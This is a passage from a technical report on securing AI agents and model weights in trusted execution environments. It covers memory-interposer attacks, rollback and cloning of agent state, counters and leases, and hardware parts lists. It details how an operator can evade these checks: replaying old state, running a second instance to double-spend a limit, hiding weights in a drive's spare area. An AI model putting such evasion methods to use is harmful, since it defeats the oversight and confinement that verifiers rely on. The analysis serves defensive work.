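Intel offers a cryptographic integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. However, DDRop shows that an old block with its old tag still passes the check. The tags also don't stop TEE.fail, because that attack doesn't change any data. A verifier should still prefer machines with evidence that this mode is switched on.

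Restoring freshness with a tree of counters, as in the first SGX processors, would address the cause of Battering RAM's replay and DDRop's dropped writes. If the encryption also used the counters, writing the same data twice would produce different ciphertexts, which would remove the repetitions that TEE.fail exploits. Chuang and colleagues say that more research is needed to make such protection work with large encrypted memories, which can now be up to 1 TB instead of 512 MB. Any solution would also require new processors. Fabricked and Mior would probably still work against a counter tree, because the misdirected writes never reach the part of the chip that would update it.

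Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will end SGX after that processor generation and concentrate on TDX, while supporting existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. The program that signs TDX reports is currently an SGX program, so later processors will need another signer. Intel plans to improve attestation but has given no dates. A better signer would not by itself stop an attacker from putting old contents back into the guest's memory.

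Checks for interposers at start-up are cheaper but easy to evade, because a device like Battering RAM can behave like an ordinary connection until the checks end. A test of memory speed might catch a board that slows the bus, as earlier DDR5 boards did, but DDRop runs at the normal speed. The operator normally has to switch a server off to fit a board, so an unexplained shutdown may be a sign of tampering. However, servers shut down for many ordinary reasons, and a board planted during delivery needs no later shutdown. An operator could also remove the board before an inspection.

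For current hardware, Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specified processors in physically secure places, which means trusting whoever guards the site as well as the chip.

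## Detecting the rollback of stored state

An operator can often roll a system back without attacking the processor. Protected memory loses its contents when a machine restarts, so a system that must survive restarts has to save its state to disk. The operator, who controls the disk, can wait for a restart or cause one, then supply an older copy of the state.

### Why encryption and sealing do not help

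The key that seals a program's state depends only on the program and the machine, so while both stay the same, it opens yesterday's file as well as today's. Yesterday's file also passes every tampering check, because the program wrote it. Sealing keeps the operator from reading or altering the state, but nothing in a sealed file shows whether a newer one exists.

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains how a restart can hide a rollback. While a program is running, it can keep a hash of the disk's contents in protected memory and detect if the disk returns old data. An operator can avoid this check by crashing the machine, which erases the hash, and then replacing the disk's contents with an older copy. The restarted program can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash. A limit on password guesses therefore fails even if the program saves its count to an encrypted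 disk, because the operator can restore an earlier count.

Restoring old data can also do harm when the data contains no count. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-STORE* that restoring an older version of a model's weights can bring back known flaws such as backdoors.

### The iPhone 5c

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) demonstrated that an attacker can keep guessing an iPhone 5c's passcode by copying the phone's flash memory and restoring it after every few guesses. Several experts had suggested this method in early 2016, when the FBI could not unlock an iPhone 5c that it had recovered from a terrorist suspect, but the FBI's director told reporters, "It doesn't work."

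The phone encrypts its data with keys that depend on the passcode and on a secret number inside the main chip. An attacker therefore has to guess the passcode on that phone, which imposes a one-minute wait after the sixth wrong guess and can erase everything after the tenth. But restoring the flash memory also returned the count of wrong guesses to its earlier value. Skorobogatov entered six passcodes, restored the old contents and could then enter six more.

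Each round took about 90 seconds. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all takes at most

10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,667 rounds,

or about 40 hours. With copies of the flash chip prepared in advance, a round took 45 seconds and the total fell to about 20 hours. A six-digit code would take about three months. The parts cost under $100, and the method left the encryption intact.

The 5c did not have a Secure Enclave, the separate security processor that Apple has built into iPhones since the 5s. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that this processor has its own small storage, apart from the main flash memory. Phones first released in fall 2020 or later have a storage chip with "counter lockboxes", which handle each passcode attempt as follows:

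1. The Secure Enclave sends the chip a value derived from the passcode and the phone's secret number.
2. The chip adds one to its count of attempts.
3. If the count is over the limit, the chip erases the lockbox, and nobody can decrypt the user's data any more.
4. Otherwise, the chip checks the value. If it is correct, the chip releases the secret needed to decrypt the data and sets the count back to zero.

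Restoring the main flash memory does not change this count. Cutting the power after a wrong guess does not keep the attempt from being counted either, because the chip counts it before checking the value.

### Checking the state against a counter

The lockbox protects one small count. A monotonic counter can protect a state of any size, because only the counter itself needs trusted storage. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe the procedure that most such systems share. Suppose an agent's state consists of objects o₁ to oₘ, such as its conversation log, its account balance and its permissions. To save the state, the program does the following:

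1. It hashes each object and then hashes the results together: D = H(H(o₁) ‖ … ‖ H(oₘ)).
2. It joins D to the counter value n for this state, hashes the two together and signs the result.
3. It stores the objects, n and the signature on the ordinary disk.

After a restart, the program checks the signature, compares n with the trusted counter, and checks the objects against D. If the file contains 7 and the counter reads 8, the program rejects the file. The operator cannot change the 7 to an 8 without the signing key and cannot decrease the counter.

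The comparison is reliable only if the connection to the counter is secure. Sommer and colleagues require an authenticated channel, since otherwise the operator could answer in the counter's place or replay an old answer. The counter must also save a new value permanently before confirming it. Somebody other than the operator has to control the creation of counters, because the operator could otherwise make an old state valid again by attaching a new counter to it and setting that counter to the matching value.

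SGX leaves rollback detection to the application's developers. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, by Jangid, Chen and colleagues, reports that developers find it hard to build and test.

### A crash between two steps

Saving a state and raising the counter are separate operations, and the machine can crash between them. Suppose the disk contains state 7, the counter reads 7, and the program has just computed state 8.

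If the program raises the counter before saving the new state and crashes in between, the counter reads 8 but the disk still has only state 7. After the restart, the program rejects state 7, and state 8 no longer exists, so a power failure at that moment locks the system out permanently. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) points out that the program cannot distinguish this crash from an attack, so it may report an honest operator as an attacker.

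Writing the state first avoids the lockout. After a crash the counter still reads 7, and the program continues from state 7. This seems harmless if the program had not yet acted on state 8, but the operator can keep the unused state 8 and exploit it later:

1. In state 7 the agent has $100. The operator sends it a question about its balance, which leads to a state 8 that still has $100.
2. The operator crashes the machine before the counter changes, and the agent restarts from state 7.
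3. This time the agent receives a bill and pays $60. This gives a different state 8, with $40, and the counter goes up to 8.
4. The operator restarts the agent from the state 8 saved in step 1. Its number matches the counter, so the agent has $100 again.

Accepting a state one number ahead of the counter would make things worse, because the operator could then choose between states 7 and 8 immediately after the crash.

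Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, presented what they call the first system that fully ensures state continuity. Strackx and Piessens, in *Ariadne*, set the requirement that a program should either recover its last stored state or stop when it detects tampering. Brandenburger and colleagues describe the solutions of this type as a variation on two-phase commit, in which a program first records what it is about to do and then makes the decision final. In the example, a scheme like this could work as follows:

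1. The program saves its next input to the disk, next to state 7.
2. It changes the trusted record from 7 to 8 and includes a hash of the input.
3. It computes state 8 from state 7 and the input, saves it, and only then acts on it.

If the machine crashes before step 2, state 7 is still the latest and nothing has happened outside. If it crashes after step 2, the program reads state 7 and the saved input and computes state 8 again, so nobody is locked out. The hash prevents the operator from substituting another input.

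Recomputing the state works only if the same input always gives the same result. Language models may give different results for the same input because of random sampling and rounding. An agent can avoid this problem by treating each model reply as an input. It saves the reply before changing the trusted record, and after a crash it reads the saved reply instead of running the model again.

### Where to keep the latest number

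The early SGX processors came with trusted counters, but TDX and SEV-SNP have none. A confidential virtual machine therefore needs a counter elsewhere.

The counter can be kept in a TPM on the same server, but each increment is deliberately made to take several milliseconds so that nobody can run the counter up to its maximum, as Brandenburger and colleagues explain. SGX's counters are slower still. Sommer and colleagues cite 60 to 250 milliseconds per update, or about 4 to 16 updates per second, and report that the counters wear out within days. The delay would be acceptable for an agent that saves its state every few minutes, but not for a busy database. Keeping the counter in one machine also makes it harder to move the system to another, and the latest number is lost if the machine breaks.

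Some storage chips have a small area protected against replay. The chip accepts a write there only with an authentication tag that depends on a shared secret key and on the chip's own count of writes. Apple's lockbox chip goes further by counting passcode attempts itself and detecting physical tampering. Skorobogatov recommended a related defence for ordinary flash memory, in which the chip must answer a fresh challenge. As with a TPM, the operator has physical possession of these chips, so an operator with a laboratory can try to break them unobserved.

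#### A group of other machines

ROTE and Nimble spread the record over a group of TEEs on several machines. This removes the dependence on a single chip, but enough of the group has to remember the latest number. Suppose there are N machines, the program waits for w of them to confirm each update, and it asks r of them after a restart. If

w + r > N,

at least one of the machines it asks also confirmed the latest update. With three machines, two confirmations and two answers are enough, and one machine can be switched off. If one of the machines may give an old number, a single machine in common is not enough, because it could be the faulty one. The groups then have to share at least two machines. Four machines with three confirmations and three answers achieve this, since 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and one machine can still be missing.

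These calculations assume that failures are rare and independent. A suspect operator who owns all the machines can restart them together, which erases the number from all of them at once if it is stored only in memory. Spreading the record across machines helps most if enough of them belong to parties who would not cooperate with the operator.

Sommer and colleagues put the delay from such freshness services at 1 to 76 milliseconds per update. Groups of this kind are already in use. Chu and colleagues give the example of the messaging service Signal, whose key-recovery system uses a modified version of Raft, a protocol for keeping the same log on several machines.

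#### The clients

In LCM, a system presented by Brandenburger and colleagues, each person or program that uses a service stores a small, fixed amount of information about the history it has seen. If the operator rolls the service back and the same client returns, the client's record no longer matches the service's history.

The service numbers every operation and tells clients which of their operations are "stable", meaning that enough other clients have seen them. Suppose there are three clients, A, B and C, and A's payment is operation 7. Once B completes operation 8, both A and B have seen the payment, so it is stable among a majority. A can wait for this before relying on the payment.

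Until clients return, an operator can show different histories to different groups of them. LCM guarantees only that the operator cannot later merge these histories without a client noticing. It assumes that all clients are honest and trust each other. An operator that can register its own clients could make them the majority. In tests, a simple database with LCM ran at 72% to 98% of its speed with SGX alone. Unlike a TPM counter, LCM continues to work when the service moves to another machine.

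#### Copies of the disk

A system that detects a rollback must stop if nobody has the newer data. Rollbaccine keeps that data by copying every write to at least one other machine, and after a rollback it restores the disk from the copy. It runs inside the confidential virtual machine, beneath the file system. Applications need no changes, whereas Nimble requires developers to mark the state that needs protection.

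Waiting for the other machine at every write would be slow. Programs already mark the writes that must survive a crash, so Rollbaccine waits only for those and copies the rest in the background. In most tests by Chu and colleagues, Rollbaccine reduced speed by at most 19%, but a simulated mail server, which marks many of its writes, lost 71% of its throughput. On write-heavy tasks, Rollbaccine was 208 times faster than Nimble.

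Rollbaccine cannot protect data that a program has not flushed to disk. If a program that limits password guesses does not flush its updated count, the operator can crash the machine before the count is saved. The disk can then return the old count, which is correct behavior after a crash, but the last guess is no longer counted.

| Where the record is | What must stay honest and available | Measured cost |
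|---|---|---|
| TPM | That one chip | Several milliseconds per increment |
| SGX's own counters | That one machine | 60–250 ms per update; worn out within days |
| Apple's storage chip | That one chip | Not published |
| ROTE or Nimble | Enough machines in the group | 1–76 ms per update for services of this type |
| LCM | All clients honest; more than half active to confirm an operation | 2–28% lower throughput than with SGX alone |
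| Rollbaccine | At least one other machine with the data | Up to 19% in most tests; 71% lower throughput for a mail server |
| CVM-Store | An outside counter service | About 2.5–10% longer running time for files and logs |

The percentages come from different workloads, so they are a poor guide to which system is faster. The middle column matters more to a verifier, because a suspect can reach a TPM in their own server but not a counter in the verifier's office, even if both run the same algorithm. All of these systems except Apple's also rely on a processor TEE to perform the check correctly, and the memory attacks described earlier could undermine that check.

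### What a crash can still erase

CVM-Store, the storage system built by Sommer and colleagues for confidential virtual machines, uses a counter service run by an outside party. Contacting the service after every write would be slow, so CVM-Store groups writes into periods called epochs and reports to the service once per epoch. An operator who crashes the machine can return it to the last reported epoch but no earlier. In the stricter "blocking" mode, new changes wait until the service has confirmed the epoch, and a crash loses at most one epoch. In the faster mode, a crash can lose two.

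With a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds to the service, contacting it after every operation took 7.3% to 9.7% of running time. With epochs of 281 milliseconds, this fell to about 2.5% for files and logs, because the program contacted the service less often. The rest of the protection is fast enough for large models. CVM-Store saved a 105 GB training checkpoint of Llama 3 8B at about 6.5 GB per second, as fast as an ordinary unprotected file system.

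Losing a quarter of a second of work can be enough to defeat a limit on guesses. Suppose a program allows ten guesses and can check all ten within one epoch. The operator submits ten, reads the answers, and crashes the machine before the epoch ends. The program restarts with its count at zero, as it would after an ordinary rollback. Shorter epochs don't solve this unless they are too short for even one guess. The program has to wait for the counter service to confirm the new count before it reveals whether a guess was right. Likewise, an agent should wait for confirmation before it sends a payment. CVM-Store lets an application request an update at a chosen moment, so only actions with effects outside the program have to be delayed.

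Repeated crashes would at least be noticed, because CVM-Store requires the outside party to attest the machine again and supply the disk key after each restart. If the verifier plays this role, it can count the restarts and withhold the key after too many.

### States the program never meant to save

A saved state often consists of several files, which do not all change on disk at the same instant. Operating systems also delay, merge and reorder writes to make storage faster. The disk can therefore temporarily hold combinations of old and new data that were never meant to be kept. An operator who watches every write can save one of these combinations and start the program from it. Researchers call this a transient snapshot attack.

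Suppose an agent has a single-use approval to delete a customer's data. It marks the approval as used in one file and adds the deletion to a list of tasks in another. If the task list reaches the disk first, the disk briefly holds both the listed deletion and an approval that still appears unused. An agent started from the disk's state at that moment could carry out the deletion and use the approval again.

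Encrypting individual files does not prevent rollback. Intel's file library for SGX, introduced in December 2016, prevents anyone from rolling back part of a file, but it uses the same root key for successive versions, so each version opens correctly, including the intermediate ones.

A single signature over all the objects, as in the procedure above, lets the program detect and reject a mixture of old and new files. The program must also change from one complete state to the next in a single step, or an accidental crash could leave it with a mixture it must reject. CVM-Store writes the new version of its index to an unused place on the disk and then switches to it. A crash therefore leaves either the old index or the new one, and both describe a complete state.

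### Rollback with permission

Strict protection against rollback can hinder honest operators. If a new version of an agent corrupts its own files, the sensible repair may be to restore last week's state, which a counter is meant to prevent. Burke and colleagues built Rebound, a system that permits such repairs but records them.

Rebound restores an old state by saving its contents as a new state, so the counter never goes down. Suppose the counter is at 8 and an administrator wants to return to the contents of state 5. A separate attested program checks whether the rules allow it, logs the request and the reason, and saves the contents of state 5 as state 9. Anyone who reads the log can see that state 9 is a restoration and who asked for it.

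The log has to be part of the protected state. Otherwise an attacker could roll back the list of available versions instead of the system itself. For example, if the developer withdrew version 3 because of a security hole, the attacker could show the administrator an old, correctly signed list on which version 3 still looks safe. Rebound signs the history and the list of withdrawn versions together with the latest counter value, so an old list fails the check.

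Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on GitLab, a service for building and releasing software. Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the time of complex ones. After 100 releases, saving or restoring an object took 0.5 to 1 second. That is fast enough for weekly releases but would be slow for an agent that saves its state after every message.

A record of the rollback is enough for some purposes. An auditor who finds three restorations in a year, each after a documented fault, has little reason to worry. But a record is not enough if the agent's owner fears that the operator will use a rollback to reset a spending limit, because the money may be gone before anyone reads the log. The rules could then let the operator restore program files but not counts of guesses, payments and used approvals, since restoring those counts would not undo the events outside the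 machine that they record.

### What an accepted check proves

If a program checks its state against a counter and accepts it, the program has resumed from the latest state recorded by that counter. To rely on this, a remote verifier needs attestation that the software performs the check, and a reason to trust whoever keeps the counter. The verifier can also have the program include in the attestation report a hash of the verifier's nonce, the counter value n and the state's hash D. If the verifier remembers n and D from the previous attestation, it can detect a later rollback itself, much as a client does in LCM.

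A counter alone does not stop cloning, because the check does not track how many systems have passed it. Two instances that start from copies of state 8 both read 8 from the counter and pass. A copy rebuilt from the weights and the conversation log does not have to read the counter at all.

Older states remain wherever the operator stored them. Raising the counter from 7 to 8 only makes the approved software refuse state 7. State 7 contains nearly the same conversation, files and passwords as state 8, and anyone who later obtains its encryption key can read them all.

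## Preventing two live instances

Any number of instances can pass a counter check at the same time if they all start from the latest state. Attestation does not reveal the extra instances either, because two instances of the same program have the same measurement and each report describes only the instance that requested it. On SEV-SNP, two guests have different report identifiers, so a verifier who receives both reports can tell them apart, but an operator can hide the second instance by not sending its report.

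### A spending limit, used twice

Suppose an agent may spend $500 a day. Its latest state is number 8, it has spent nothing today, and the trusted counter reads 8. The operator starts instances A and B from copies of state 8 and asks each to make a different payment of $500. The agent raises the counter before every payment. The outcome depends on when it compares the counter with its own number:

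| Step | Counter | Agent checks only at start | Agent also checks after raising the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B start from state 8 | 8 | Both pass | Both pass |
| A raises the counter | 9 | A pays $500 | A finds 9, one more than its own number, and pays $500 |
| B raises the counter | 10 | B pays $500 | B finds 10 instead of 9 and stops |

The check at the start cannot catch B, because state 8 is the latest state at that moment. With only that check, an operator running n instances can spend $500n. The later check catches B just before it pays. If the operator pauses A until B has also raised the counter, both instances read 10 and stop, so the operator has halted the agent but gained no money.

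*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) explains that the attack works only if the instances overlap. If B starts after A has saved state 9, the counter forces B to load state 9, which records the $500 as spent.

The later check covers only actions for which the agent raises the counter. B can still answer questions or produce an alternative reply without using the counter.

### The study of 72 SGX applications

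For their January 2026 study, Briongos and colleagues took applications from two public lists of SGX projects. They left out libraries and frameworks, which nobody can clone until someone builds an application with them, and projects without documentation. They then read each design, checked whether it saved sealed state, and asked whether a second instance would give the operator a real advantage. Merely stopping the service did not count. The 14 applications that failed, about 20%, fall into three groups:

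| Type of application | Number open to cloning | What the operator gains | Use of counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases kept in memory | 5 | Can show two customers different contents | No saved state to roll back |
| Databases and similar services that save their state | 7 | The same, and can show old contents after a supposed crash | 3 of the 7 |
| Proxies that hide who sent a request | 2 | Can give each user a separate instance and see who asked for what | No saved state to roll back |

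BI-SGX, one of the three applications with counters, lets scientists run computations on other people's private data. The researchers attacked a repaired version that numbers each stored item with the current counter value. They ran two instances and had both raise the counter before either read it. Both instances then read the same value and stored different data under that number, so the operator could choose which item a scientist's query would use. Comparing the counter before and after the increase, as in the spending example, would have exposed the second instance.

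Databases were the most vulnerable, with 9 of 14 open to cloning. The researchers judged that the attack did not apply to any of the seven machine-learning applications, but these trained models or answered separate queries. An agent with a budget and a memory is more like the databases.

The 20% figure covers these lists, which are mostly research projects, and is not an estimate for commercial products. The researchers worked mainly from written designs, and 58.3% of the projects had no complete public source code.

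### Blockchains that use TEEs

A blockchain is a record, or ledger, that many computers keep in agreement. It fixes an order of events that the operator of one machine cannot change, so it should be a good defence against forking. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain platforms that use SGX and found five open to forking, four of them through cloning alone and one through both cloning and rollback. They tried out attacks on test versions of three platforms:

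- **Phala** is a blockchain from the company whose separate framework ran tee_hee_he. Each machine sends the blockchain a sign of life about every 45 seconds. The researchers started a second instance from the first one's saved data and cut it off from the blockchain. The first instance kept sending signs of life while the second answered customers' queries from its old state.
- **Secret Network** encrypts a query but leaves the address of the program it is meant for readable. The researchers changed the address, so a different instance of the same program answered with its own, different state.
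- **Ten** has its machines draw random numbers, and the machine with the lowest number writes the next batch of transactions. A registration fee is supposed to make extra instances expensive. An operator can pay it once, clone the registered instance from its saved keys, and submit the lowest of several draws.

Phala's signs of life proved that one instance was connected, but the customer was talking to a second one. The researchers proposed that Phala include the current block number in every answer, so that customers can recognize an old state. The system Ten registered keys that a second instance on the same machine could also open, so they proposed that it identify each instance by a key that is never saved. They tested only SGX systems but expect other TEEs to have the same weakness.

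### Remedies

The remedies differ in whom the verifier must trust besides the processor's maker, and in what they do to the second instance.

| Remedy | Whom the verifier must trust | If the network fails | Effect on the second instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection through the processor's cache | Whoever states the processor model | No effect | Reveals it, and the program can then stop |
| Limit in the firmware | The firmware's developer | No effect, except during a migration | Prevents it on the same device |
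| One-time identity | The registration service or ledger | The registered instance can continue, but a restarted one cannot register | Denies it credentials |
| Lease | The service that grants leases, and a clock | The instance must stop when its lease ends | Denies it credentials until the lease is free |
| Clients comparing histories | All the clients | A split can stay hidden | Reveals it afterwards |

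#### Checks on one machine

CloneBuster, the detector described earlier, relies on the limited space in the processor's cache. The cache consists of sets, each with W places for data. Every instance fills m places in the same agreed sets, so two instances push out each other's data if 2m > W. With W = 16, as on the test machine, m has to be at least 9. The method can also allow N instances and detect one more, if

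N × m ≤ W < (N + 1) × m.

For N = 2 and m = 6, two instances fill 12 places and fit, but three would need 18.

Briongos and Soriente tested the detector while other programs kept the processor busy. With m = 12, the longest observation period and their simplest classifier, it missed a clone in at most 1.2% of periods and raised a false alarm in at most 2%. It slowed applications by no more than 4%. Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high for constant use, because a program that stopped at every alarm would have a 63% chance of stopping within 100 periods if the alarms were independent. The detector is better suited to short critical operations, such as raising a counter and then saving the state.

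A more basic problem for a verifier who suspects the operator is that CloneBuster has to know the processor's cache layout, and a cloud provider could misreport the processor model. Its developers say they designed it to defend against an attacker who has taken over the operating system, not a malicious provider. Its restriction to a single machine also matters more for a confidential virtual machine that gets its disk key from a key broker, because a second instance could start on another server.

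Firmware can enforce the limit directly. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, which extends processors based on the open RISC-V design and is intended for cars and small connected devices. The trusted firmware counts instances with the same measurement and refuses to start more than a set number, one by default. It includes this number in the attestation report, so the verifier learns that the device allows only one instance. During a migration, the new instance stays disabled until the firmware switches execution over from the old one. A similar limit in server processors would give a verifier direct evidence about one machine, but not about any others.

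#### One-time identities

A service outside the operator's control can tell instances apart if each has a key of its own:

1. When the agent starts, it generates a new pair of keys in protected memory. It never writes the private key to disk.
2. It includes a hash of the public key and the service's nonce in its attestation report.
3. The service checks the report and registers the public key as the agent's only valid one.
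4. Banks and other services accept only requests signed with the matching private key.

Instance B has the same software and saved state as A, but it generates a different key, so the bank rejects its requests. In Twilight, a payment network, the sender encrypts each payment with the key of one registered instance, so a clone that receives the same message cannot decrypt it.

A crash destroys the private key, so the restarted agent has to register a new one. The service cannot tell whether the old instance crashed or only lost its connection, so it has to cancel the old key when it registers the new one. The old instance then loses its authority immediately if the bank checks the register before every payment, but both instances can pay for a while if the bank relies on an older copy. A one-time key also doesn't prove that the restarted agent loaded its latest state, so the agent still needs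 a counter.

A ledger can replace the single registration service, as Briongos and Soriente describe for Narrator, a group of TEEs that protects other programs from forking. Narrator would be useless if an operator could clone the group during setup, so each new member writes an identifier derived from its machine to a blockchain. A second instance on the same machine finds the identifier there and does not join. ROTE, the similar system mentioned earlier, relies on a trusted administrator for this step.

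A ledger on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin can temporarily split into two branches, and Wilde and colleagues point out that an operator could then register one Narrator instance on each. Registration also takes time, because new blocks appear about every 12 seconds on Ethereum and every 10 minutes on Bitcoin. The program needs a connection to at least one honest computer in the blockchain network, but the operator controls its connections.

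#### Leases

Unlike a registration, which lasts until somebody cancels it, a lease expires on its own. The service gives one instance the right to act for, say, 60 seconds, and the instance has to keep renewing it. If the instance crashes or loses its connection, the service waits for the lease to expire and can then give it to another instance. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) suggests using leases to limit how many instances run at once, for example to slow down password guessing.

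The holder must stop using a lease by the time the service can give it to another instance. Suppose A receives a 60-second lease and the operator slows A's clock to half speed. After 60 seconds the service gives the lease to B, but A's clock shows only 30. For the next minute, both instances treat the lease as their own. The operator could also pause A just after it checks the lease and resume it once the lease has expired, so that A sends its payment without checking again.

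T-Lease counters both tricks on SGX. It uses a fast clock in the processor that the operator can alter only by interrupting the program. The program detects interruptions and checks the clock's speed against instructions whose duration the operator cannot change. Intel TSX, another processor feature, cancels the request if an interruption occurs between checking the lease and submitting the result. In most tests, the clock reduced performance by at most 5%.

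A bank can check on its own clock whether a lease has expired before it makes a payment. Leases are weaker when they cover a decryption key, because an instance that has received the key to a model's weights can keep using it after the lease ends unless its software deletes it. The verifier can check that the published code deletes the key, but neither the service nor a key broker can take back a key that has leaked.

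The length of the lease determines how long a network failure the agent can survive. With a 60-second lease renewed every 20 seconds, the agent can survive a break of 40 to 60 seconds, depending on when the break begins. An hour-long lease would let it survive longer breaks, but after a crash its replacement might have to wait an hour to start.

#### Clients comparing histories

In LCM, a system by Brandenburger and colleagues, clients keep a record of the service's history and can discover that two instances have given them different histories. This works only if both instances have answered clients.

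Checking that all clients see the same history can fail to reveal a second live instance. FastKitten runs programs for a fixed group of Bitcoin users. In every round, all clients sign the latest state they know together with their new inputs, so a rollback would produce a mismatch. Wilde and colleagues found that an operator could still cheat in a lottery by giving the same signed inputs to two instances and publishing only the draw it prefers, because every client would see the same history. An operator who runs several copies of a language model and posts only the best reply is equally hard to catch.

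One solution is for the clients to agree in advance on the one-time key that will sign the draw. Another is to encrypt each result for the client, so that the operator cannot read the results and choose between them. Seven of the 29 platforms do this. Encryption does not help with an agent's public posts, which the operator can read.

### Virtual TPMs

Many virtual machines have a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the security chip. It provides the same kinds of signing keys, registers and counters, but how well it protects them depends on where it runs and where it stores its state.

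If the virtual TPM runs on the host outside any TEE, the operator can copy its keys and counters together with the virtual machine. In the spending example, A and B would then have separate counters, both reading 8. Each instance would raise its own counter to 9, pass the check that stopped B when they shared one counter, and pay $500. Both virtual TPMs would also sign with the same key, so a service that identifies the agent by this key could not tell the two instances apart.

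A virtual TPM can instead run inside the confidential virtual machine, for example in SVSM on AMD hardware. The operator then cannot read the TPM's memory as long as the processor's protection holds. If the TPM starts empty at each boot and generates new keys, those keys can serve as a one-time identity, but its counters do not survive a restart. If it saves its state to disk, the operator can copy or roll back that disk, so the TPM itself needs an outside counter. A verifier should therefore not trust a virtual TPM's counter as it would trust one in a physical chip.

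### One authorized instance and one existing instance

With registration or leases, an outside service can ensure that only one instance at a time is authorized to act for the agent, but it cannot prevent the operator from keeping a second instance running without credentials. Whether this does any harm depends on what the second instance can do without them.

For a spending limit, a second instance is harmless if the bank rejects its payments. A limit on password guesses is harder to enforce, because a program that stores the correct password can check guesses on its own. The approved software must therefore get permission from an outside service before checking each guess, and it must be the only software that can open the stored password.

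These protocols are least useful for an agreement to confine a model, because an operator who has the weights in readable form can run them with other software that has no permission check.

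## Signed parts lists and proof of location

An operator who gets a model's weights out of protected memory has to store them somewhere, and the nearest place may be another part of the same server. Besides its main processor and GPUs, a server contains several smaller computers. A solid-state drive has its own processor and working memory as well as flash storage. Some network cards have processors and storage and run a complete operating system. The management controller, a small computer on the main board, lets staff restart or repair the server remotely and keeps running when the rest of the server is off. Memory expanders have their own controllers and can add hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

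Data in the permanent storage of these parts survives a restart, and even reinstalling the server's main software. Any of them can hold a 32-byte key, and the larger ones can hold a model's weights. The processor's attestation report does not cover these parts, so a verifier who wants to rule out hidden copies needs a reliable list of the hardware.

### What a parts list contains

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the physical components of a product. *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes a template with entries for the list's author and date, the product and its version, the names and locations of the companies involved, and each component's type, part number and technical details. The template also covers production details such as quantities and delivery times. If a vendor buys a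 finished assembly, such as a network card, the list can show the card's own parts beneath it.

A working group of companies and government agencies wrote the template for buyers who worry about banned suppliers, insecure parts and shortages. In one example, a buyer searches the lists for suppliers in Shenzhen after a lockdown there. The template is less suited to a verifier looking for hidden copies. It is voluntary and records the parts at the time of sale, so later replacements appear only if someone updates the list. It includes the provider of a component's firmware but no method for tracing the firmware's origin. Most entries describe a product rather than an individual machine, so thousands of servers can share one list.

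CISA recommends further work toward merging the template with formats for software parts lists, such as CycloneDX. CycloneDX can also describe hardware, and its files can carry a digital signature. Somebody still has to connect the list to a particular machine.

### From the factory to the acceptance test

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, defines a "platform certificate" in which the manufacturer signs a list of one computer's components, with serial numbers where they exist. The certificate also identifies that computer's TPM, so nobody can pass it off as the list for another machine.

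A server can check individual components, such as drives and network cards, using a protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The server asks the component for its certificate, which traces back to the component's maker, and sends it a nonce. The component signs the nonce with its private key and can also sign hashes of its firmware. The verifier compares those hashes with a reference integrity manifest, a list of correct values signed by the firmware's supplier. In *Platform Security Services Overview*, Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury (2023) call the combined check of hardware, firmware and software "platform attestation".

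NIST, the US standards institute, has a guide to such checks, by Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. According to Eclypsium, a security company that took part in the project, the guide's definition of integrity requires that a device be genuine and have undergone only authorized and expected changes. With a platform certificate, the check of a new server works roughly like this:

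1. The manufacturer assembles the server, records its components and signs a platform certificate that identifies its TPM.
2. The manufacturer ships the server. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that some methods lock the server until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know.
3. The customer starts the server with a program that collects the details of every component it can find.
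4. The customer's checking system encrypts a random number with the public key of the TPM named in the certificate. Only that TPM can decrypt it.
5. The system compares the components with the certificate and the firmware hashes with the reference values. If everything matches, the customer accepts the server.
6. The customer repeats the check during use. When a technician replaces a part, an authorized party signs a supplement to the certificate.

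The US National Security Agency advises agencies that run national security systems to do acceptance tests using TPMs and platform certificates, according to SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*.

These tests protect an honest customer from counterfeiters and from tampering during delivery. Here the customer is the operator, who may want the altered part and can falsify the results of a test run on their own machine, so the verifier must either run the test or watch it closely.

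### What an electronic inventory misses

A signature on a parts list shows who vouched for it, but the list can still be wrong. A manufacturer may copy a supplier's false entry in good faith, or leave out a part on its government's orders.

The inventory program can find only parts that respond to it. Even a correct response does not prove that the part is inside the server, because an altered drive could forward the verifier's nonce to a genuine drive elsewhere and return that drive's signed response.

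Suppose the operator has fitted an interposer like DDRop's, which can make protected memory return old data. The platform certificate is genuine, the TPM responds correctly, and the program finds every component on the list. An ordinary memory module reports its model and serial number without signing them, and the interposer can pass this information on unchanged. The interposer reports nothing about itself, so the server passes the test, although someone who opened the case could see the interposer.

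A drive's spare area is harder to check because it belongs there. Flash cells wear out, and a drive needs free space to move data around, so it contains more memory than it offers to the server. Suppose a drive offers 960 GB and contains 1,024 × 2³⁰ bytes of flash, or about 1,099.5 GB. The spare area is then

1,099.5 − 960 = 139.5 GB.

The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 140 GB. The drive needs some of the spare area for its own operation, but an operator who stores each weight in one byte instead of two needs only 70 GB. Eight such drives together have more than 1.1 TB of spare area, about as much as the largest open models take up.

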